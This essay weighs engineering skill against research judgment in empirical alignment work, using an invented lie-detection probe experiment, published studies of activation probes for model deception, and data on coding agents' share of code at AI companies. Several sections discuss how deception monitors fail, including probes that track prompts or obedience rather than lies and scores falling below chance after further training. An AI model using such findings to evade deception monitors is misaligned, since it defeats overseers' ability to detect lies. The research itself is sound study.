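# Is engineering skill losing value relative to research judgment in AI alignment work?

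## How an alignment experiment is made, and where engineering and judgment enter

Empirical alignment research is the part of AI safety in which researchers run experiments on AI models to find out whether the models behave as their developers intend, and to work out how to make them do so. It takes engineering skill to build and run the experiments, and research judgment to decide which ones are worth building and what the results mean. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, hire for the two under separate titles. Research engineers mainly build and run experiments and the systems they run on, and research scientists mainly set the questions and draw the conclusions, though many people do some of both.

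Coding agents have unsettled this division. A coding agent is an AI system, such as Claude Code or Codex, that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. These agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Some people in the field conclude that alignment research is now short of good judgment rather than engineers. Others reply that researchers learn how models behave by building experiments by hand, and that engineering still limits how much research gets done. Following one experiment from start to finish makes this disagreement easier to weigh.

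### An invented experiment on lying

This experiment is fictional and its numbers are invented. Only the figures credited to a named study are real.

A small team wants to know whether it can detect a language model's lies by looking inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. If lies leave a trace in the activations, a monitor could detect them even when the output looks innocent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that researchers often argue that a sufficiently capable scheming model would be very hard to tell from an honest one by behaviour alone, which is why looking inside appeals to them.

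The team makes a compromise when it chooses the question, before anyone writes code. The dangerous case is strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve something. The team instead studies lying, in the sense of stating what one believes to be false, because it is easier to produce on demand, and hopes that the answer carries over. If lies told on request turn out to have little in common with strategic deception, the project may have lost most of its value at this step.

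Next comes the design. The team picks the simplest instrument available, a linear probe. It takes the list of activations *h* at the end of an answer, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p(lie) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until *p* is high on the answers labelled as lies and low on the others. The team still has to decide which layer and word to read from, how many answers to hold back for testing, and what score would count as success. With equal numbers of lies and truths, random guessing scores 50% on average.

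The team collects 2,000 answers from one model, half of them true and half lies. The true answers come from general-knowledge questions about rivers and planets. The lies must be about things the model would otherwise get right, so the team has it play a salesman with a motive to mislead and asks it about used cars and loans.

Smith and colleagues regard this step, making trustworthy examples, as the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. They worry that examples labelled as deception may not be deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice may be executing a reflex that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, like an opossum playing dead. A model playing a deceitful character may only be following instructions within a fiction. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case the apparent lie is better described as honest. To separate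 these possibilities, researchers need more experiments in which they vary the prompt slightly, change what the listener seems to believe, and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

The next stage is running the experiment, which means loading the model, feeding it the prompts, storing the activations, fitting the probe on 1,600 answers, scoring it on the remaining 400 and plotting the results. In 2026, a team gives most of this to a coding agent. An experiment this small takes so little work to run that this is hardly a separate stage, but running a large one across hundreds of chips that stall or fail is a full-time job.

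The probe scores 95%, which is believable because *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes detect deception with more than 90% accuracy on some reasoning models. The team could write up its finding, but somebody asks for a second test set in which every question appears twice, once with a true answer and once with a lie, so that the topics match. The same probe scores 53% on 400 of these answers, because it has learned to detect conversations about cars. Guessing on 400 answers typically strays about 2.5 percentage points from 50% (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 400), so 53% is almost no evidence that the probe detects lies.

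A little algebra shows how this happens. Suppose topic moves the activations along one direction, *u*, with strength *a*, and lying moves them along a perpendicular direction, *v*, with strength *c*:

h = a·t·u + c·y·v + noise

Here *t* is +1 for sales talk and −1 for quiz questions, while *y* is +1 for a lie and −1 for a truth. In the original data *t* always equals *y*, so training cannot separate them. If the noise is equal in all directions, the fitted weights point along a·u + c·v, and the probe's score on a new answer is a²t + c²y plus noise. If topic leaves a mark three times as strong as lying does (a = 3c), it counts nine times as much in the score. This does no harm while *t* and *y* coincide, but once the team matches the topics, *t* carries no information about *y* and the score is nearly useless. Testing on 400 held-back answers did not reveal the problem, because *t* equaled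 *y* in those answers too.

Several people could have caught this sooner. Whoever designed the test could have asked what else differed between the two piles of answers. Whoever assembled the data could have read fifty answers from each pile and noticed that one was about cars and the other about rivers. Someone could also have run a quick control by training a classifier on the words of the question alone, without the activations, and it would have scored about 95% too. Reading the probe's few mistakes might have turned up a truthful quiz answer about the Model T Ford, flagged as a lie. Code review would have found nothing, because the code followed the specification exactly.

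The team must again decide what to do next. It can drop the project or retrain the probe on matched pairs. But to get both a truth and a lie in reply to the same question, it has to instruct the model differently each time, so the instruction now reveals the label.

### The same trap in published work

Real lie detectors have this second problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three language models answer factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They kept 8,916 answers and ran eight earlier probes on them. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3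 70B.

However, every true answer followed one system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and every false answer followed another, so a probe could score well by detecting only the prompt. To test this, the researchers put both kinds of answer under the same persona prompt. One probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, which is worse than guessing. The scores of two other probes hardly changed.

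Von Klinski and colleagues then investigated what the failing probes had been tracking. In one test they paired a correct sum that broke a formatting instruction with a wrong sum that obeyed it. All the earlier probes scored below chance, except one whose scores were reversed on some of the other tests. Obedience and truth had been correlated in the training data, and the probes had learned to track obedience. The researchers added training examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, and a probe trained on the mixture scored 0.976 under the shared prompt. But on a newer model, Gemma 4, one older probe passed all three of their tests for such confusions and still scored only 0.171 under the shared prompt, so there are probably more confusions that nobody has identified.

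According to the paper, coding assistants wrote scripts and functions, which at least one author checked, and an AI pipeline drafted the questions. The first author verified every retained question, label and response by hand. The ideas, design and interpretation came from people. This is one team's account of its own work, but it closely matches the division of labour assumed in the argument about engineering.

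Researchers can also misread a result as more alarming than it is. Some studies find that probes score well below chance on deceptive answers; Taufeeque and colleagues report an average of 0.376 across four models after a round of further training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that such scores can come from the examples used to fit the probe, rather than from models learning to hide what they know. If the model is supposed to answer truthfully in every example, the true answer is always the one the task prescribes, and the probe may be tracking either. In a yes-or-no task that calls for deception, the two are opposites, so a probe that scored 0.624 at ranking the prescribed answer correctly would score 0.376 as a detector of truth, whether or not the model still represented the truth internally.

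### Engineering skill, research judgment and taste

Engineering skill is the ability to implement, debug, scale and maintain experiments and the systems they run on. In the invented case, it covers everything from loading the model to drawing the plot, as well as keeping the code reusable. Research judgment is the ability to choose problems, design experiments, interpret results and decide when to stop. It covers choosing to study lying rather than strategic deception there, requiring matched topics, and deciding whether to spend another week on the project.

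Many researchers call the latter "research taste", though some define it more broadly than others. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on deception detectors, uses the term for the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's decisions throughout a project, wherever the right answer is not obvious. Choosing the problem is the most visible part, but taste also includes telling an interesting anomaly from noise, sensing that an experiment will be inconclusive, and finding the main claim in messy results. Nanda thinks that it draws on explicit knowledge of the field as well as gut feeling, and that people mostly learn it.

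*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. It distinguishes this from implementation, which covers writing code, debugging and running experiments. The benchmark assigns the two kinds of work to different AI models. The Researcher describes experiments in words and never sees any code, while the Coder writes and runs each experiment and reports back. The Coder is the same in every trial, so differences in the final score come from the Researcher's choices. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test the ability to pick problems, because the problem is given in advance.

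The two definitions classify some debugging decisions differently. Suppose someone tracing a crash notices that one batch of answers is suspiciously short and decides to investigate. On Nanda's account, that decision is an exercise of taste. Under the TasteVal procedure, it belongs to the Coder, and the Researcher learns of it only if the report mentions it. Jaffe and Sherburn concede that their Researcher has only a partial view of the implementation, though letting one model do both jobs made no measurable difference to its results. That is some reassurance about the method, but their tasks have a fast and trustworthy score, so the finding may not apply to work like the lie-detector team's, where the score was fast but misleading.

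### Hard cases at the border

During training, engineers watch for odd patterns in the loss, a running measure of the model's prediction error. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 chips for nearly a month. After the team replaced the component that feeds in the data, the loss looked noisier than before. The pattern reminded them of a shuffling bug from a few years earlier. They found that the new component read each document straight through, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill a whole batch. Reshuffling the data took about an hour.

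A worse fault did not show up in the loss curve. Two days into the relaunched run, the loss was falling smoothly, but the model did worse on tests than an older 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same stage. The team had already tested nearly every other change, so their main suspect was the way they had split the larger model across chips. They trained a small model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The cause was a random seed that every chip in a group shared when each should have had its own. The fix took a couple of lines of code. Finding the fault took a firm expectation of how good the model should have been and a controlled comparison, which are both research skills, but it also took people who could read the training framework.

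Setting up a fair baseline, the simpler or older method that a new one has to beat, also takes both judgment and engineering. Von Klinski and colleagues had a standard rule for deciding which layer of the model each probe should read. For two of the older probes, the rule would have picked layers 4 and 5, which are far too early for this type of probe to work well, so they used layers 22 and 36 instead, chosen for good performance on a separate dataset. Following the rule would have been easy to defend, but it would probably have given their own probe an unfair advantage over those two. To notice the problem, someone had to know which layers usually work and check which ones the rule was picking.

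A surprising result may come from a bug. Reiter (2025) points out in *do a sanity check on your experiments* that software engineers expect at least one bug in every 100 lines of even well-tested commercial code. Most research code is tested far less. Reiter's project on reproducing published evaluations found that many errors showed up as anomalies. In one case, the team investigated because two systems had performed identically. Quick sanity checks are also the most frequent advice in *my most common advice for junior researchers*, a 2026 essay. Noticing an anomaly requires a prior idea of what the number should look like, and following it up requires going into the code. People also search much harder for errors after a disappointing result than after a score of 95%.

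An evaluation harness is the hardest case to classify as engineering or judgment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the infrastructure that runs a test from end to end: it supplies instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the results. How a test is run and graded can greatly change a model's score, even though the work seems routine. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. The same model scored 78% when an outside colleague swapped the scaffold, the software that lets the model act as an agent, and 95% after the benchmark's makers corrected the grading of eight tasks and dropped a ninth that had become impossible.

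Some of those grading errors penalised tiny rounding differences. How close a number must come to count as a reproduction is a scientific question, but someone had answered it in a line of code without quite realising it. The errors were much harder to see when the best agents scored about 20%, because a wrong grade hardly matters on a task that no agent can do. Anthropic similarly warns that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

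One workable way to separate engineering from judgment is to look at what goes wrong. A failure is one of engineering if the code doesn't follow the specification, and one of judgment if the code follows the specification but the specification doesn't answer the question. The shared random seed was an engineering failure, and the cars and rivers were a failure of judgment. This rule classifies failures fairly well but people badly, because when a strange number first appears, nobody knows which kind of failure caused it, and finding out takes both skills. Hugging Face's team found a coding error by running a controlled experiment, and the invented team could have caught its design error through the routine work of reading its own data.

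### What "losing value" can mean

People who say that engineering skill is losing value may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

People who say engineering skill is losing value may mean its value to research. Let R(E, J) be the amount of useful research produced by E hours of skilled engineering and J hours of good judgment. The value of one more hour of engineering is then the extra research it produces, ∂R/∂E, which is small if an agent can do that hour's work in minutes. Engineering loses value relative to judgment when the ratio of ∂R/∂E to ∂R/∂J falls. This can happen even while both rise, so engineers could become more useful than before and still become less valuable relative to people who choose experiments well.

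People who say engineering skill is losing value may be talking about pay. Salaries depend partly on what a skill adds, but also on how many people have it and how much employers want research. A laboratory that is doubling in size may bid up engineers' salaries even as each hour of their coding matters less.

Or they may mean value as training. A skill can be worth learning for what it teaches long after machines do the job better, which is why schools still teach arithmetic by hand. If researchers come to understand models by writing and debugging experiments, a student who skips that work misses understanding that the time saved can't replace. But engineering might also stay well paid for years while teaching very little that a careful reader of results couldn't learn elsewhere.

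### The argument in four premises

The case for judgment over engineering rests on four premises:

1. Implementation has become cheap. Coding agents turn a specified experiment into working code and completed runs at little cost in human time.
2. Cheap implementation shifts the scarcity. Once almost anyone can have an experiment built, research runs short of people who know which one to build and what its result means.
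3. Judgment resists automation, so people will have to go on supplying it.
4. People can acquire judgment without doing the implementation themselves.

The first two premises together support the claim about value to research. They are not enough on their own, because if AI systems came to choose and interpret experiments as well as people do, both human skills would lose value. On TasteVal's narrow tasks, the best model has already used computing power more efficiently than the human experts did, so the claim that judgment resists automation also needs evidence. The premise about acquiring judgment matters most to anyone deciding what to study. Without it, the field could be right that judgment is scarce and still wrongly tell newcomers to skip the engineering.

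*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) lists five properties that decide how soon AI takes over a research task: how easy the output is to check, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists, and how many fields the work has to combine. By these criteria, running a standard test suite on a new model is relatively easy to automate, and designing a new test for a particular behaviour is harder. What Africa calls formalization, such as defining deceptive alignment precisely enough that a test for it measures the right thing, is harder still, and deciding what the field should work on is hardest. In March 2026, Africa expected near-full automation of specified work within 6 to 12 months for most alignment tasks, and no substantial automation of research taste within 18 months. Africa advised the field to stop funding implementation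 capacity and invest in researchers with good taste.

Africa's evidence is stronger for the forecast about specified work, which is supported by several benchmarks that models had nearly saturated. Africa called the quantitative evidence on formalization "Thin!" and asked readers to send better benchmarks. The essay does not discuss how people acquire taste, although advice to stop paying for implementation depends on it.

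The invented experiment only partly fits this scheme. Writing the probe is specified work, and deciding what counts as a lie is formalization. But matching the topics, the step that saved the team, is ordinary experimental craft, in the middle of the range. A person might think of it without looking at the data, or only after an hour with it.

People who hold the opposing view start from that hour with the data. They say that researchers learn how models behave by working with them directly, and that someone who has only read an agent's reports won't know when a report is too good to be true. They add that building and running experiments still takes skilled people, whatever an agent can do with a clean specification. Africa's own essay gives them some support. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Africa's team or its contacts that smart executors, people who can carry a project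 through, are a key labour bottleneck. But in the same essay, Greenblatt names a lack of taste about what to pursue as the primary bottleneck. These claims can both be true if the people in short supply are those who can do both, in which case ranking one skill above the other would be of little use to anyone hiring.

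## How much of the implementation AI now does

People usually support the first premise, that implementation now takes little human effort, by citing the share of a company's code that AI writes, such as half at one company or more than 90% at another. They conclude that engineers matter less. AI companies have published enough of these figures since 2024 to trace the rise, but they have not all counted the same thing.

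### The figures in order

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025 he put the number at well over 30%, but described it as the share of checked-in code that involved people accepting AI suggestions. Under that wording, a change might count even if AI had contributed only a few of its lines. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet, Google's parent company, for a figure of 50% of new code.

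Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve.

When OpenAI made its coding agent Codex generally available in October 2025, it said that nearly all its engineers used Codex, up from just over half in July, and that they were merging 70% more pull requests each week. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, and merging it means accepting those changes. These figures measure adoption and output, but OpenAI did not say how much of the code AI wrote.

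Anthropic's own record is the fullest. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before Claude Code's research preview in February 2025, and at over 80% in May 2026. The company's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October 2026, puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%.

Amodei's forecast failed as a prediction about programmers in general. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which only 47% of developers used AI tools daily, and Google, despite strong incentives to move quickly, was still at about half in early 2026. Inside Anthropic, the forecast came true a little late. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported the company's statement in January, four months after the deadline. If only merged production code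 counts, the first published figure above 90% is for September 2026, a year late, and whether that figure qualifies depends on what the prospectus means by a contribution.

### What each figure counts

Anthropic's figures of more than 90% in January and more than 80% in May cover different code, according to a company footnote. The figure of 90% or more, which the company's leaders cite, includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines that engineers merged into production and that the company can trace to Claude. It is conservative because the tracing has gaps, and the untraced lines include auto-generated code that nobody typed either.

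The broader count is more relevant to alignment research, because almost none of the code in the hypothetical lie-detector experiment would reach a production codebase. The team would write one script to collect answers, another to fit the probe and a third to draw the plot, and might throw them all away a month later. Claude probably writes a larger share of that kind of code than of the code that runs Anthropic's products, since a mistake in a throwaway script does less harm and people are more willing to delegate it.

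The September figure is harder to interpret. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also does not state in the prospectus how much of Claude's code reaches production without human editing. Some of the rise from 80% to 90% may therefore be due to a change in how contributions were counted.

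The same doubt applies to the two figures for output. In June, Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the prospectus, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), the average daily volume of code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If both figures measure the same thing, output per engineer grew 5.6-fold (45 / 8) from one quarter to the next, doubling about every five weeks. Newer models that arrived in the meantime could explain a jump of that size, but so could a looser definition of "contributed" than of "merged".

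Averages could also explain part of it. Anthropic's June article refers to engineers "on average" in one place and to "the typical engineer" in another, and the average can be much higher than the typical figure when a few people run large teams of agents. If nine engineers out of ten produce 8 times their old volume and the tenth produces 378 times, the average is 45, but the typical engineer is still at 8. It is unclear from the published wording whether the definitions match, so it would be unwise to draw a trend line through the two points.

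A little arithmetic shows that the shares and the volumes fit together only loosely. Call an engineer's daily output in 2024 one unit. If output is now *M* units and Claude writes a share *s* of it, the rest comes to:

code not credited to Claude = (1 − s) × M

With M = 8 and s = 0.8, the code not attributed to Claude comes to 1.6 units, more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. With M = 45 and s = 0.9, it comes to 4.5 units. Anthropic's engineers are surely not typing four times as much as they used to. One of them said in an internal discussion that they hadn't written any code for about five months. For the rest to fall below the 2024 level when M = 45, Claude's share would have to exceed 97.8%. So either Claude's real share is well above the stated minimum, or much of the rest is machine-made as well.

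The formula also shows that AI's share of the code is a poor measure of labour saved. If an engineer types as much code as in 2024 and agents add seven times that amount, AI writes 87.5% of the code but saves the engineer no typing. Whether agents have replaced human coding or added to it depends on what engineers have stopped doing. At Anthropic, engineers have largely stopped typing code and mostly direct agents and review their work.

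Lines of code and commits (saved sets of changes) were a rough guide to effort when people had to type the code, but they have become a poorer one. Anthropic notes that GitHub, where most of the world's software is built, recorded about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026.

### Measures closer to useful work

Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and it has published several other metrics that come closer to measuring finished work.

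One measure is the success rate of Claude Code sessions. Another Claude model judges each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic warns that changes in the mix of tasks can move the rate in the short term. The rate also doesn't account for mistakes that nobody notices during the session. If an agent had built the probe that learned to detect cars, it would have delivered working code and a 95% score, and the judge would very likely have recorded a success.

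The open-ended tasks include engineering work beyond writing code. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the incident. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. In April 2026, Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the job would have taken a human four years. No one was about to spend four years on it, so this is new work more than time saved, but maintenance of this kind is as much a part of engineering skill as writing new code.

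Anthropic repeats a more controlled test with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The goal and the scoring are set beforehand, so the task is almost purely implementation. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't predict savings on a real training run, but the comparison with people on the same task is still valid.

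None of this shows how much more research people get done. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which sensibly leaves out the extra tools and clean-up jobs that people take on only because they have become easy. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, as many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or the exact wording of the question.

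METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has been more critical of this sort of evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines an earlier survey that asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. Anthropic relied mainly on their answers to conclude that the model could not automate research. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%. Respondents read in the introduction that the survey would help decide whether the model fell under a higher safety level, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic followed up only with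 them. METR found that one of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic's report counted that person as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but because of outside evidence.

Most of these faults do not apply to the poll of 130, which had eight times as many respondents and asked for a quantity, but METR's doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work still does. In METR's 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers, AI slowed them down by about 20% on average, but they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better at estimating. The developers overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (1.2 / 0.8). If Anthropic's staff did the same, a perceived fourfold gain would be a real gain of about 2.7. The size of the error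 may differ, but it would have to be much larger to eliminate the gain.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking the share of a company's AI research and development that AI performs, a measure that doesn't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the task from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where the AI works entirely alone. At AL4 the AI completes most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

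By this method, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was fully autonomous, but more than 90% was at least a collaboration between a person and AI. A Claude model rated the work and may overstate or understate Claude's role, but a consistent bias would distort each month's figure more than the rise between them.

Outside the companies, the usual yardstick is METR's time horizon. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define it as the time humans typically take over the tasks that a model completes half the time. They first timed people with relevant expertise on each task, then ran the models on the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

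P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as *t* grows, and σ is the same squeezing function as in the probe. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and that probability is one half, so *h* is the horizon.

Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, cites 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and METR could only put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Anthropic estimates that the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

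A 50% success rate is low for work that someone will rely on. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues put the best model's horizon at 80% reliability at 1 hour and 10 minutes, much shorter than the leading models' horizons at 50%. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks. Writing and running the lie-detector experiment from a finished specification would be such a task, taking a skilled person perhaps two or three days, but it would not include noticing that the topics differed.

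### What this establishes about the first premise

Anthropic drew the line between engineering and judgment itself in April 2026. In the system card for Mythos Preview, the document on testing and risks that accompanied the model, it described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". It also put the overall effect well short of a doubling in the pace of its AI progress. By August little had changed in that respect. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the company's merged production code, and that Anthropic considered its research significantly faster for the help, but not yet twice as fast. (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that pace from outside, with most of the key evidence redacted.)

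The first premise is right for a specified experiment of modest size. Agents beat skilled people at speeding up code against a fixed test, and they complete about half of the software tasks that would take a person two days. Researchers who use them estimate that they get several times as much done. Anthropic even says that "the doing" now takes almost no human time, though it still takes computing power.

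The evidence is thinner for experiments that are large or loosely specified. About a quarter of the most open-ended sessions still fell short in May 2026, and someone has to identify which ones. Chan and colleagues observe that researchers running large experiments have to spread the work over many machines and watch for failures, and that monitoring a big training run involves rules of thumb and improvised interventions. When they wrote, they found little data on how well AI does this, whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams, or how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. Anthropic's figures cover the whole company or its research staff in general, so applying them to alignment teams is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one for scripts and test runs, which are much the same in any team.

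But writing code is only part of engineering. In August Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and in September it wrote more than 90% of the code. Leading a task is a much stricter standard than writing the code for it, because Claude can write every line even when an engineer has chosen the approach, broken up the problem, rejected two attempts and checked the third. The index covers research as well as engineering, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much engineering people still do, but it does rule out reading the 90% as the share of an engineer's job that has gone.

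Counting lines also gives too little weight to debugging. The shared random seed that was spoiling Hugging Face's training run took a couple of lines to fix, which would hardly affect a count of merged code, whoever typed them. Nearly all the engineering work was in finding the fault. Agents can do some of this work too, as Claude did when it searched for the debugging flag. How much they can do has to be judged from the session success rates and the time horizons, because the 90% figure has almost no bearing on it.

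## What cheap code does to the value of engineering and judgment

The second premise is that judgment becomes scarce in research once implementation is easy. Whether it does depends on how much judgment code can replace. The lie-detector team had to decide which layer of the model to read from, but with an agent writing the code, it can fit a probe to every layer instead. More code can't make up for the unmatched topics, though, because every probe trained on the same answers would learn to detect cars.

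Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is worth little without the other. The elasticity of substitution, *e*, measures how easily one input replaces the other. At zero, the scarcer input sets a hard limit on output, and 1 is the dividing line between complements and substitutes. Thomas Kwa (2026), in a note on METR's website, used this measure to work out what the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported would mean for research.

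### Kwa's model

A researcher divides a fixed amount of working time between coding and everything else. Before AI, coding takes a share *s* of that time (time now, not Claude's share of the code). AI then multiplies the code produced per hour by *a*, the coding speed-up, and leaves all other work as slow as it was. Let *C* be the amount of code and *J* the amount of other work, each measured relative to its level before AI. Kwa combines them with a standard formula from economics:

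Y = [s·C^r + (1−s)·J^r]^(1/r), where r = (e−1)/e

When *e* is 1, this becomes C^s · J^(1−s).

The researcher moves hours from one activity to the other until the last hour spent on each adds the same amount. Solving for that point gives the new share of time spent coding:

new coding share = s·a^(e−1) / [s·a^(e−1) + 1−s]

Putting the new hours back into the first formula gives researcher uplift, the number of times more useful research the person now produces:

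U = [s·a^(e−1) + (1−s)]^(1/(e−1)), or a^s when e = 1

Code output grows by the speed-up multiplied by the change in coding time, which simplifies to M = a^e · U^(1−e).

Suppose the researcher used to code for half the day and the speed-up is 8:

| Elasticity *e* | New coding share | Growth in code output | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 26% | 4.2 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 50% | 8.0 | 2.83 |
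| 2 (substitutes) | 89% | 14.2 | 4.5 |

Faster coding shifts researchers' time away from coding only if coding and judgment are complements. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, the researcher still codes for half the day and produces eight times as much code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding because each hour produces more. So the second premise doesn't follow from faster coding alone.

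Kwa's researcher can move hours freely between coding and other work, so an extra hour is always worth the same in either. Research engineers and research scientists have less freedom. Kwa doesn't model them separately, but the same formula applies to a pair in which one person only codes, the other does everything else, and neither changes their hours. The value of an extra hour of coding relative to an extra hour of other work then changes by a factor of a^((e−1)/e). With a speed-up of 8 and an elasticity of 0.5, this ratio falls to one-eighth of its level before AI, because the coder's extra hour is worth about 60% less and the other person's is worth about three times as much. At an elasticity of 1 the ratio doesn't change, and at 2 it rises 2.8-fold.

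The pair also does worse than two people who can each do both jobs. When coding and judgment are complements, the pair's output rises 1.78-fold, compared with 2.18-fold for the flexible researchers, because the coder has nothing useful to do with the time saved. Judgment therefore becomes scarcest when engineers can't supply any of it.

*J* is a simplification that covers all work except coding, including writing, meetings and running experiments. Some of that work, such as watching a large run for failures, is clearly engineering. This matters for the argument about judgment because time no longer spent coding may not go to choosing experiments at all.

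### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Nobody outside Anthropic knows the speed-up or the elasticity, but the company has reported that code output grew eightfold. Kwa calculates the speed-up that each elasticity would require to produce that growth. If code and other work are complements with an elasticity of 0.5, the share of time people spend coding falls to 17%, so each hour of coding has to yield 23 times as much code, and uplift is 2.75. If they are substitutes with an elasticity of 2, people spend 83% of their time coding, so a speed-up of 4.8 is enough, and uplift is 2.91. Even an elasticity of 3 raises uplift to only 3.07.

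The results are close together because two effects nearly cancel. Complements imply a huge speed-up in something that has become less useful at the margin, while substitutes imply a modest speed-up in something that remains very useful. The cancellation is partly luck, because M happens to be 8. Kwa shows that near an elasticity of 1, the sensitivity of uplift to *e* is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M is about 7.4.

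Kwa's estimate can't be extended to the autumn just by substituting the later 45-fold figure from the prospectus, which Europa Press reported. With 45 in the same formulas, uplift is 3.7, 6.7 or 12.2 for elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively. The first result would require a 550-fold coding speed-up. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes the figure as a measure of code volume, not of an equivalent gain in productivity.

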